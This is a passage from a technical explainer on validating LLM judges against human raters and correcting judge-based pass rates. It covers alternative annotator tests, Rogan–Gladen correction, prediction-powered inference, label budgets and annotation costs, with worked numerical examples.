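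When human agreement is close to zero, a judge that labels at random can pass the test. In simulations, such a judge never passed when the raters' agreement, measured by alpha, was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

They also used simulations to choose c, since simulated items have known correct labels. With 200 items, four possible labels and c set to 0.1, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, the test still accepted 88% of the better judges. Pass-or-fail labels need more data, since the test accepted only 82% of the better judges even with 200 items.

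One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, has both human ratings and known answers. People sorted its small photographs into ten categories. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on tasks with clear answers, but weaker evidence for using it on grading essays or chat replies.

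### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 judge-dataset pairs. Of these, 71 (35%) passed with a standard prompt that asked the model to reason first, and 95 (47%) passed with the best prompt for each judge. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck.

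About 100 items were often enough. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the typical number needed was 111. This figure leaves out the judges that never passed, so it doesn't mean that 100 items will always be enough.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. On loneliness, the human raters' alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.69 when the best judge's ratings replaced one in three of theirs.

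Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. But at least four of those 16 passes must come from the five datasets where the raters' alpha was below 0.2. Four of these five record which of two outputs people preferred, the kind of judgement many model rankings use. The raters' alpha on those four ranged from 0.01 to 0.12, so a pass there shows little more than that the judge's choices are about as unpredictable as another person's.

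Whether a judge is accepted also depends on the test used. On the nine datasets where both tests could run, AltRA-Test and the Alt-Test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They accepted similar numbers of judges, 44 and 42, but often different ones. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine judges and the Alt-Test accepted none. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests' different margins, and without known answers nobody can say which verdicts were right. A report should therefore name the test and its settings as well as the result.

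An earlier study also found that agreement with human raters depends on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of 11 models with human ratings on the 20 datasets of JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o's kappa with people was 0.84 on one test of whether answers follow instructions, 0.05 on categorical ratings of conversations about everyday topics, and below zero on the safety of chatbot replies. Refusals explain part of the poor safety results, because the researchers replaced invalid answers with random labels.

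Bavaresco and colleagues also found that LLM judges agreed with human raters less on model-written text than on human-written text. On graded scores, the judges agreed less with experts than with non-experts. A judge validated against crowd workers on human-written text therefore needs a new test before it replaces experts who grade chatbot replies.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing either test doesn't show that the judge is fair between models. Both tests normally pool the answers from all models, so a judge whose errors differ between models can pass if it does well on average. If 300 test items come from 16 models, each model supplies about 19, so leniency towards one of them will barely change the overall agreement.

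Researchers can run the test separately for each model, just as Calderon and colleagues recommend running it separately for each subject area, with a single correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge that is slightly too lenient on one model and slightly too strict on another could stay within the margin on both and still rank them in the wrong order.

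Passing the test on one set of questions doesn't show that a judge can replace human raters on another. The statistical guarantee applies only to items like those in the sample, judged by the same model with the same prompt. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the ordinary instruction-following items to 0.58 on an adversarial set, and the kappa of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Researchers should repeat the test when the questions change or the developer updates the model behind the judge.

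A judge can also pass while ignoring a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters who disagreed on the right answer. Judges that followed the larger group often passed, but judges that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

A judge can agree with people too well when the differences between them matter. If it always gives the majority view, it makes the panel more consistent and hides the range of opinion. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead use an equivalence test, which the judge passes only if replacing a rater with it neither lowers nor raises agreement by more than the margin. Their model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on ratings of political claims (p = 0.155). A failure may mean that the model is worse than people, that it is more consistent, or that there is too little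 data, since equivalence takes a lot of data to establish. In Omar and colleagues' version of the test, a simulated judge exactly as accurate as the raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

The group-wise variant of AltRA-Test addresses minorities more directly by running the test separately within each group, with every panel drawn from that group's ratings. The researcher can require the judge to pass in every group. This variant needs at least three ratings per item from each group, which few datasets have. DICES-350 is an exception, since 123 people each rated all 350 of its chatbot conversations for safety.

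Omar and colleagues divided these people into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when everyone was pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

The researchers conclude that the variant exposed a misalignment that pooling had hidden. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the failures were narrow. Chance could also explain a failure, since a good judge with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would fail at least one about half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation when three models fail in the same group, but all three were tested against the same 22 people. More ratings from Latinx people would help settle the question.

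## Correcting automatic scores with a small set of human labels

A judge that fails the tests in the previous section can still help estimate a model's pass rate. If raters label a few hundred answers, an analyst can measure how far off the judge's average is and correct it. This fixes only the average and doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

### Why raw scores flatter weak models

Call the true pass rate θ. Wrong passes push the reported rate up and wrong fails push it down, so:

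bias = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

A weak model produces many bad answers, which gives the judge many chances to pass one by mistake. With a strong model, most of the possible mistakes are wrong fails. The two cancel when

θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

For the judge in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, the crossover point from the first section. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers but wrongly fails only 1% of good ones has a crossover point of 97%, so it overrates almost every model.

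### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To undo the bias, start from the formula for the reported rate and collect the terms that contain the true rate:

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Then solve for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge gave a rate of 66% for the model whose true rate is 60%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60.

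Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues applied it to LLM judges. In practice the analyst has only estimates of the two error rates, and mistakes in them carry over to the result. The corrected rate is 63% if the analyst uses the calibration set to estimate the specificity and gets 0.75 instead of 0.70, and 56% if the estimate is 0.65. The formula can also give impossible values. A reported rate of 25% would become −8%, which the analyst would have to report as zero.

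### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend combines three sources of uncertainty: the judge's pass rate, its specificity and its sensitivity. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

1.96 × √(A + B + C) / J

where J is Youden's J and

- A = p × (1 − p) / N, for a reported rate p on N judged answers
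- B = (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / n_bad
- C = θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n_good

Here n_good and n_bad are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. The adjustments add one right and one wrong verdict to each group, make a similar addition to the judged answers, and move the centre of the interval slightly. They keep the interval's coverage close to its stated level when a group is small.

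Suppose the judge has graded 5,000 answers from the 60% model, and both the judge and human raters have labelled another 200. If the sample is typical, 120 of the 200 are good and 80 are bad. Then A is 0.00004, B is 0.00042 and C is 0.00027, and the interval is 60% plus or minus 8.9 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so even unlimited judged answers would only shrink the margin to 8.6 points.

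Lee and colleagues tested the interval with this same judge in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates. At every rate, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the raw score almost never did, except near the crossover point. They also tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

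The analyst can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to include. Specificity matters most for a weak model, since most of its answers are bad, and sensitivity matters most for a strong one. When both error rates are small, the best split is roughly

n_bad / n_good = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot with about ten good and ten bad answers, then filling the rest of the calibration set according to the formula. For a reported rate of 66%, the formula gives 94 bad and 106 good answers, which hardly improves on the typical random sample. For a reported rate of 30%, it gives about 160 bad and 40 good. This works best when the analyst can choose from answers that already have labels, because nobody knows which answers are bad until raters have read them.

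In one worked example, with this judge and a reported rate of 30%, they estimate that an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 labels, split equally between good and bad answers. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval has no lower half. Even so, the estimate of 200 looks too low, because their formula gives a width of about 13 points. For the 60% model with 5,000 judged answers, an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 700 labels.

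### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the judge's two error rates and estimates its overall bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, such as astronomers who classify galaxies. For an average score, the estimate is:

PPI estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled ones

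The first term has an expected value of p, the judge's pass rate, and the second has an expected value of θ − p. These values add up to θ no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

In the example, the judge passes 3,300 of the 5,000 answers, or 66%. Its verdicts on the 200 labelled answers are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Raters fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
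| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the human score minus the judge's score is +1 for each of the 12 answers the judge wrongly failed, −1 for each of the 24 it wrongly passed, and 0 for the other 164. The mean difference is −12/200, or −6 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's pass rate of 66% gives a corrected rate of 60%.

The two terms come from separate answers, so their variances add up:

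margin = 1.96 × √(variance of judge's labels / N + variance of differences / n)

With N = 5,000 and n = 200, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2244/5,000 + 0.1764/200), or 6.0 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 6.8 points. PPI's margin is smaller because the differences between human and judge vary less than the human labels do.

It also works unchanged for scores on a scale. If a judge's mean score is 3.9 out of 5 and raters score the labelled answers 0.3 lower than the judge does on average, the estimate is 3.6. For such scores, Rogan–Gladen needs a full table of how often each true score receives each judge score, and enough labelled answers to fill it. Lee and colleagues simulated this correction with six grades for 1,000 papers. The judge gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265.

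PPI assumes that the labelled answers are comparable to the unlabelled ones and that the judge is independent of the labelled data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists both among the method's core assumptions. The second is easy to break by accident. If a developer keeps rewriting the judge's prompt until it matches the raters on the 200 labelled answers, the judge will look more accurate on them than on the other 5,000, and the correction will be too small. Tuning the prompt on a different set of labels avoids this problem.

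### How much weight to give the judge

Plain PPI can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge tosses a coin for every answer, the PPI estimate is still right on average, but the tosses add only noise, so its margin is 9.8 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge an adjustable weight:

PPI++ estimate = human mean + weight × (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

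A weight of 0 leaves only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The judge's scores help correct for differences between the labelled sample and the other answers. Suppose the raters pass 63% of the labelled sample, and the judge passes 68% of it but only 66% of the other answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should come down from 63%, and the weight determines how far.

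The weight that minimizes the variance is

weight = covariance of human and judge labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge's labels]

For pass-or-fail labels, the covariance divided by the variance is the raters' pass rate on answers the judge passed minus their pass rate on answers it failed. In the table above, raters passed 108 of the 132 answers that the judge passed (82%) and 12 of the 68 that it failed (18%), a difference of 0.64. Dividing this by 1 + 200/5,000 gives a weight of 0.62, which reduces the margin from 6.0 to 5.4 points.

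If the judge is useless, raters pass the same share of answers whatever its verdict. The covariance is then zero, so the best weight is also zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In practice the analyst estimates the weight from the same labels, so it is rarely exactly zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves for a simple statistical model that PPI++ does slightly worse than human labels alone when the judge is unrelated to the raters, and that a weakly related judge helps only above a minimum number of labels. A useless judge therefore does almost no harm with a few hundred labels but can do some with twenty.

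The method can help even with few labels if the judge is good enough. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated the share of a search engine's top four results that were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to human labels on 30 queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. In a separate test of three versions of a live search system, the judge's raw scores were too high for all three and could not separate them. After correction with 100 human labels, the version with the highest score was the one that later did best with real customers.

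### Which correction is more precise

The margins in the next table are for the 60% model, with 5,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The human labels alone give a margin of 6.8 points in every row.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Youden's J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
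| 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.1 | 70 | 9.3 | 6.8 |

The order is the same in every row, which matches what Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For pass-or-fail labels and large samples, PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the pass rate and error rates that make the observed counts most probable, also reaches this minimum.

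The raters passed 120 of 200 randomly chosen answers, which is direct evidence that the pass rate is near 60%. Rogan–Gladen uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so its margin in the second row is wider than the margin from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels. This holds even with unlimited judged answers and a pass rate of 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

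For scores on a scale, PPI++ is not always the best choice, because it applies the same weight across the whole scale. Human raters may give nearly the same scores to answers the judge rates 4 and 5, but very different scores to answers it rates 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals in such cases by estimating the average human score separately for each judge score.

They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. This confirms the order of the methods, but every interval was wider than the one from the labels alone. Each sample had only 41 to 49 labels, and the usual formula gives an interval of about 25 points for that many votes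 without a judge. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which was too low for them to be useful.

As J approaches zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unusable, because it divides by J and its variance grows with 1/J². The 70-point margin in the last row means that the estimate could be almost anything. Judges with a J near zero do occur. Fiedler tested Mistral Large on one model's answers to biology questions and found a J of 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that the judge is better than chance. PPI++ gets worse only gradually as J falls, but it gains nothing from such a judge either.

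Fiedler notes that a corrected score can also be further from the truth than the raw one. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the judge in the running example gives a rate of 72%, two points too high. Rogan–Gladen with 200 labels has a standard error of about four points, so it will usually miss by more. This isn't a good reason to report raw scores, because an analyst doesn't know in advance that the model is near the crossover point.

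### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

To do better than PPI++, a method needs extra assumptions or extra information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on how bad the judge can be. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, starts from the same counts as ordinary maximum likelihood. In the example, these are the four inner cells of the table (108, 12, 24 and 56) and the judge's 3,300 passes and 1,700 fails on the unlabelled answers. For any proposed pass rate, sensitivity and specificity, the analyst can calculate how probable these counts are. For instance, the probability that an answer is good and the judge passes it is θ × sensitivity. A computer then searches for the combination that makes the counts most probable.

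The constrained version searches only within a plausible range for each error rate. Shen and colleagues use a 75% credible interval, the range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value given the human labels. For a judge that is right on 108 of 120 good answers and 56 of 80 bad ones, the sensitivity must lie between about 0.86 and 0.92, and the specificity between about 0.64 and 0.75. When labels are scarce, these limits keep a few odd answers from leading the search to implausible error rates.

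The limits introduce some bias, since the true error rates will sometimes fall outside them. Shen and colleagues accept this in exchange for lower variance. They tested the method by estimating how often a classifier mislabelled toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe replies. The mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ or ordinary maximum likelihood, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. A second version groups the answers by how confident the judge was and estimates separate error rates for each group. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

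These improvements are useful but modest, and they come with weaker guarantees. The method uses the same labels twice, once to set the limits and once in the search, and the mathematical analysis covers only the simpler case where the analyst fixes the error rates in advance. Limits that are too narrow can also leave a bias that more judged answers won't remove.

### When the mix of answers changes

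So far the labelled answers have been a random sample of the batch the judge is scoring, but teams often want to reuse old labels on a new batch. Suppose the new batch has a true pass rate of only 30%, and the analyst applies the corrections from the 200 old labels. In the last column of the table, the new questions are also harder to grade, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

| Method | Same error rates | Lower specificity |
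|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 48% | 55% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | 42% |
| PPI | 42% | 49% |
| PPI++ | 49% | 53% |

If the judge's error rates stay the same, only Rogan–Gladen gives the correct pass rate. PPI subtracts the old bias of 6 points, but the bias on a weaker set of answers is 18 points. PPI++ does even worse because it starts from the old human pass rate of 60%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the calibration set's pass rate and kept the test set's at 50%.

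Rogan–Gladen makes the strong assumption that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is good or bad, and not on its length, style or difficulty. On questions that lower a model's pass rate, flaws are often harder to spot, and then all the methods fail, as the last column shows. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. Using one model's calibration set to correct another model's score relies on the same assumption, and a later section discusses the consequences for fairness.

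A different remedy is to weight each labelled question, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues do in their adaptation of PPI. This suits cases where the mix of questions changes but raters' standards and the models' behaviour on each kind of question do not. If half of the labelled questions are about maths and half about writing, but the new batch is 80% maths, each maths label gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each writing label 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The method needs labels for every kind of question in the new batch, and the estimate becomes noisy if a kind with few labels gets a large weight.

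The same researchers used a version of the Rogan–Gladen idea within their own framework to handle data in which the share of each category had changed. They counted plankton in about 330,000 underwater images from 2014, using error rates measured on images from 2013, in which plankton made up a different share. The raw machine count was wrong, but their interval contained the true count.

The safest option is to have raters label a fresh random sample from the new batch. PPI++ is then the best default, because it needs no assumption about the judge's errors. Rogan–Gladen is worth using when fresh labels can't be collected and there is evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

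### What happens when the raters are wrong

All of these methods estimate the pass rate the raters would have given if they had labelled every answer. The lenient raters in an earlier example passed 80% of the answers from a model whose true pass rate is 60%. With their labels, every correction will move the judge's 66% towards 80%. More labels will narrow the interval, but it will still be around 80%.

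Human raters' careless mistakes cause a bias even when they favour neither side. Raters have a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a judge does, and the same formula gives the rate they report. If both are 0.9, raters report 58% for a model whose true rate is 60%, and 82% for one whose true rate is 90%. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 24, and it shrinks by the same amount in judge scores corrected with these raters' labels.

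None of the confidence intervals above include this uncertainty. If some items have verified answers, an analyst can compare the human labels with them to estimate the raters' error rates, then correct the raters' pass rate with the same Rogan–Gladen formula. If a model's true pass rate is 60% and the raters' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the raters would pass 58% of its answers on average, and the formula gives (0.58 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.60.

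## How many human labels are needed and what they cost

Human labels are the expensive part of every correction in the previous section. The number of labels a study needs depends on how precise the score has to be and how well the judge predicts the raters' scores. For a model with a 60% pass rate, labeling 500 randomly chosen outputs gives a 95% margin of error of 4.3 percentage points without any judge. PPI++, the weighted correction, reaches the same margin with fewer labels.

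### What the judge adds to each label

Let r be the correlation between the judge's and the raters' scores on one model's answers. The judge's scores then predict a share r² of the variation in the human scores, and the labels only have to average out the rest. If judge scores are free and unlimited, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − r²) labels

For pass-or-fail verdicts,

r = J × √[θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))]

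where J is Youden's J, θ is the true pass rate and p is the rate the judge reports. For the running judge, r = 0.6 × √(0.24 / 0.2244) = 0.62 and r² = 0.385. Each label does the work of 1.63, so about 308 labels do the work of 500. For other margins, the numbers are roughly:

| Margin | Labels alone | With the running judge | With a judge at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 369 | 227 | 70 |
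| ±3 points | 1,024 | 630 | 195 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 1,418 | 438 |

Large savings require a very good judge. Each human label is worth 1.33 labels at r = 0.5, 2 at r = 0.71, and 10 at an r of about 0.95.

These numbers are per model, because the judge's bias can differ between models. Telling two close models apart takes even more labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gap between two models that score near 60%, a study needs about 2,350 labels per model, or 1,450 with the running judge. Fewer are usually enough if raters grade both models' answers to the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out.

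Judge scores are never unlimited. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a sample-size formula that takes this into account:

1/n* = r²/N + (1 − r²)/n

Here n* is the number of labels a study needs without a judge, n is the number it needs with one, and N is the number of answers the judge grades. To match 500 labels without a judge, a study using the judge from the running example needs 381 labels if the judge grades 1,000 answers and 320 if it grades 5,000. Grading more than 5,000 answers saves at most 12 more labels.

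Researchers have to estimate r from a pilot before they know how many labels to collect. If the pilot suggests an r² of 0.6, they will plan on 200 labels to get the precision of 500 labels without a judge. If the true value is 0.385, they will get the precision of only 325. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls just short of the recommended minimum. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

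### The limit for a judge no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores and assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model passes. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels (r²) is then at most 0.5, so a label used with the judge's scores is worth at most two labels used alone. No unbiased method that relies on a random sample of labels can do better, however many answers the judge grades.

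For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100, so it makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. The 80 answers it passes are all good, and the 20 it fails are half good and half bad. The variance of the true labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the verdicts are known, only the failed answers still have any variance, and the average over all 100 answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each human label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without the judge.

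The general proof works in a similar way. Let b be the model's pass rate, and let x be the probability that an answer is good given the judge's verdict. The variance left after a verdict is x(1 − x), and V is its average over all verdicts. Someone who guessed "good" with probability x would match the true label with probability x² + (1 − x)², which averages 1 − 2V. Dorner and colleagues show that this average cannot exceed b if the judge's ordinary agreement doesn't. V must therefore be at least (1 − b)/2, which gives

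r² = 1 − V / [b(1 − b)] ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

A label is then worth at most 2b, where b is the model's pass rate. This limit is close to 2 for a nearly perfect model and 1.2 for a model with a pass rate of 60%. The limit is higher for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a label can be worth up to 4.

Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using one model's answers in place of the answer key. Even with unlimited judge scores, a label was often worth much less than 2. With single choices from the judge, the value exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When Llama 3.1 405B judged by giving probabilities instead, the value also rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. On MT-Bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's choices with the majority of expert votes, leaving out ties.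 The value came close to 2 for some models but stayed below it for all six.

### Why agreement does not limit the bias

A judge that agrees with raters on 90% of answers is wrong on the other 10%. Its score for a model could be ten points too high if all the errors are wrong passes, or ten points too low if they are all wrong fails. If agreement is 90% on every model, a reader can be sure which of two models is better only when the judge's scores for them are more than 20 points apart. For a two-point gap, agreement would have to be above 99%.

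High agreement doesn't show that a judge saves labels either. Suppose raters pass 90% of a model's answers and a judge passes 90% at random. They will agree on 82% of answers by chance, as often as the judge in the running example agrees with raters on the 60% model. The random judge's average score is correct, but its r is zero, so the analyst needs as many labels as before to confirm that average.

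Conversely, a judge with low agreement can rank models well if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. This judge preserved the models' ranking almost perfectly.

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by answering the questions itself, and gets 80 right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, the judge marks a model correct only if the model makes the same mistake as the judge. Model A makes 15 of those mistakes and model B makes 5, so the judge gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85.

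Dorner and colleagues illustrated how a judge can reverse a ranking using GPT-4, which has 84% accuracy on MMLU. They had it judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of the same model with some of the wrong answers corrected. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models and badly scrambled their ranking, but did not reverse it. A complete reversal requires every model to be right wherever the judge is right, which real models only approximate. A judge with a reference answer would avoid this problem.

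In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings, and for many agreement measures the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks significant.

### Does the limit apply to judges in 2026?

The limit matters most when a developer tests its best model, because it then has no stronger model to use as a judge. If raters pass 90% of the new model's answers, an older judge will rarely agree with the raters more than 90% of the time.

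The limit often doesn't apply to hard tests, because the judge can be more accurate than the model it grades. The judge in the running example agrees with raters on 82% of answers from a model that passes 60%, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Nor does it cover a judge that agrees 80% of the time on a benchmark where the best model passes 57%. A judge can also be more accurate than the model if it has a reference solution, or if checking an answer is much easier than writing one. But a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee large savings. At a pass rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time to save more than half the labels.

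Kappa gives a rough estimate of how many human labels recent judges can save, because for pass-or-fail labels r is at least as large as kappa. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 on rules about unhealthy attachment, which would make each human label worth about 2 labels used without a judge. GPT-5.5 had a kappa of roughly 0.77 on requests for research misconduct, which would make each label worth about 2.5. The judge of models' self-reports had a kappa of only 0.31 with the volunteers, which would make each label worth only about 10% more. These kappas pool the answers of many models, and r for a single model may be lower.

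Disagreement among raters also limits how many human labels a judge can save. A single person's scores on MT-Bench had a reliability of about 0.43, so even a perfect judge could predict only about 43% of their variation. Each human label used with the judge would then be worth at most about 1.75 labels used without it.

### What ratings and judge calls cost

Simple ratings are cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at $0.083 each, compared with about $0.001 each for GPT-5.2. Unusable answers can raise the cost considerably. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd labels nominally cost $41 per 100, but the researchers also had to pay workers whose answers they discarded, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable labels. Labels from local students cost $69 per 100. Annotators took one to two hours to label 100 examples.

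Experts cost far more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours making 3,069 judgements of legal work written by a language model. Many of them volunteered, so the researchers estimated what the time was worth, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms and $125 for the others. The total was $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

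Prices for automatic judges also vary widely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), grading 1,000 pairs cost about one cent with a specialised decision model and $4.11 with a Gemini model. Long texts cost more to grade. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), grading with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.27 per research report, or $629 for 2,304 evaluations. The study's ten PhD-level raters covered only 12 reports, but those contained 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion. Two people labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

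A judge call can cost almost as much as crowd labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 for three crowd labels on one example. It estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 per example, and a model on the researchers' own hardware at most $0.0025.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between the two. Let c be the price of a judge call divided by the price of a human label. If the analyst first converts the judge's verdicts into accurate probabilities, the best share of judged answers to send to people is

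√[c × (1 − r²) / r²]

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that a check of a model's explanation costs $0.60 when three people do it and $0.017 when GPT-6 Astra does it, so c is about 1/35. At these prices, a study with the running judge should send 21% of the answers to people. Matching the precision of 500 human labels would take about 349 labels and 1,632 judge calls. That would cost $237 instead of $300, a saving of 21%. If judge calls were free, the saving would be 38%. If a judge call cost more than about 12% of a human label, human labels alone would be cheaper than any mix with the running judge.

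### When the expert panel has gone

For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts to write and grade 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Each expert took about five hours to assess six models' answers to one question, or 50 minutes per answer. Two experts graded every answer, which brought the total to more than 4,000 hours.

The researchers could have ranked the six models with far less work. When they drew smaller random samples of the questions, about 150 questions were enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. That would have taken roughly 1,500 hours. But they could only find this out afterwards, and models closer in performance would have needed more questions.

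Adding a seventh model is harder. Arnal and colleagues write that this becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the experts. Grading one new model on 150 questions would take about 250 hours, and a new panel might apply different standards. Even within the original panel, two experts' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29. A new panel would therefore also have to regrade some of the old answers, so that the analyst could compare its strictness with the first panel's.

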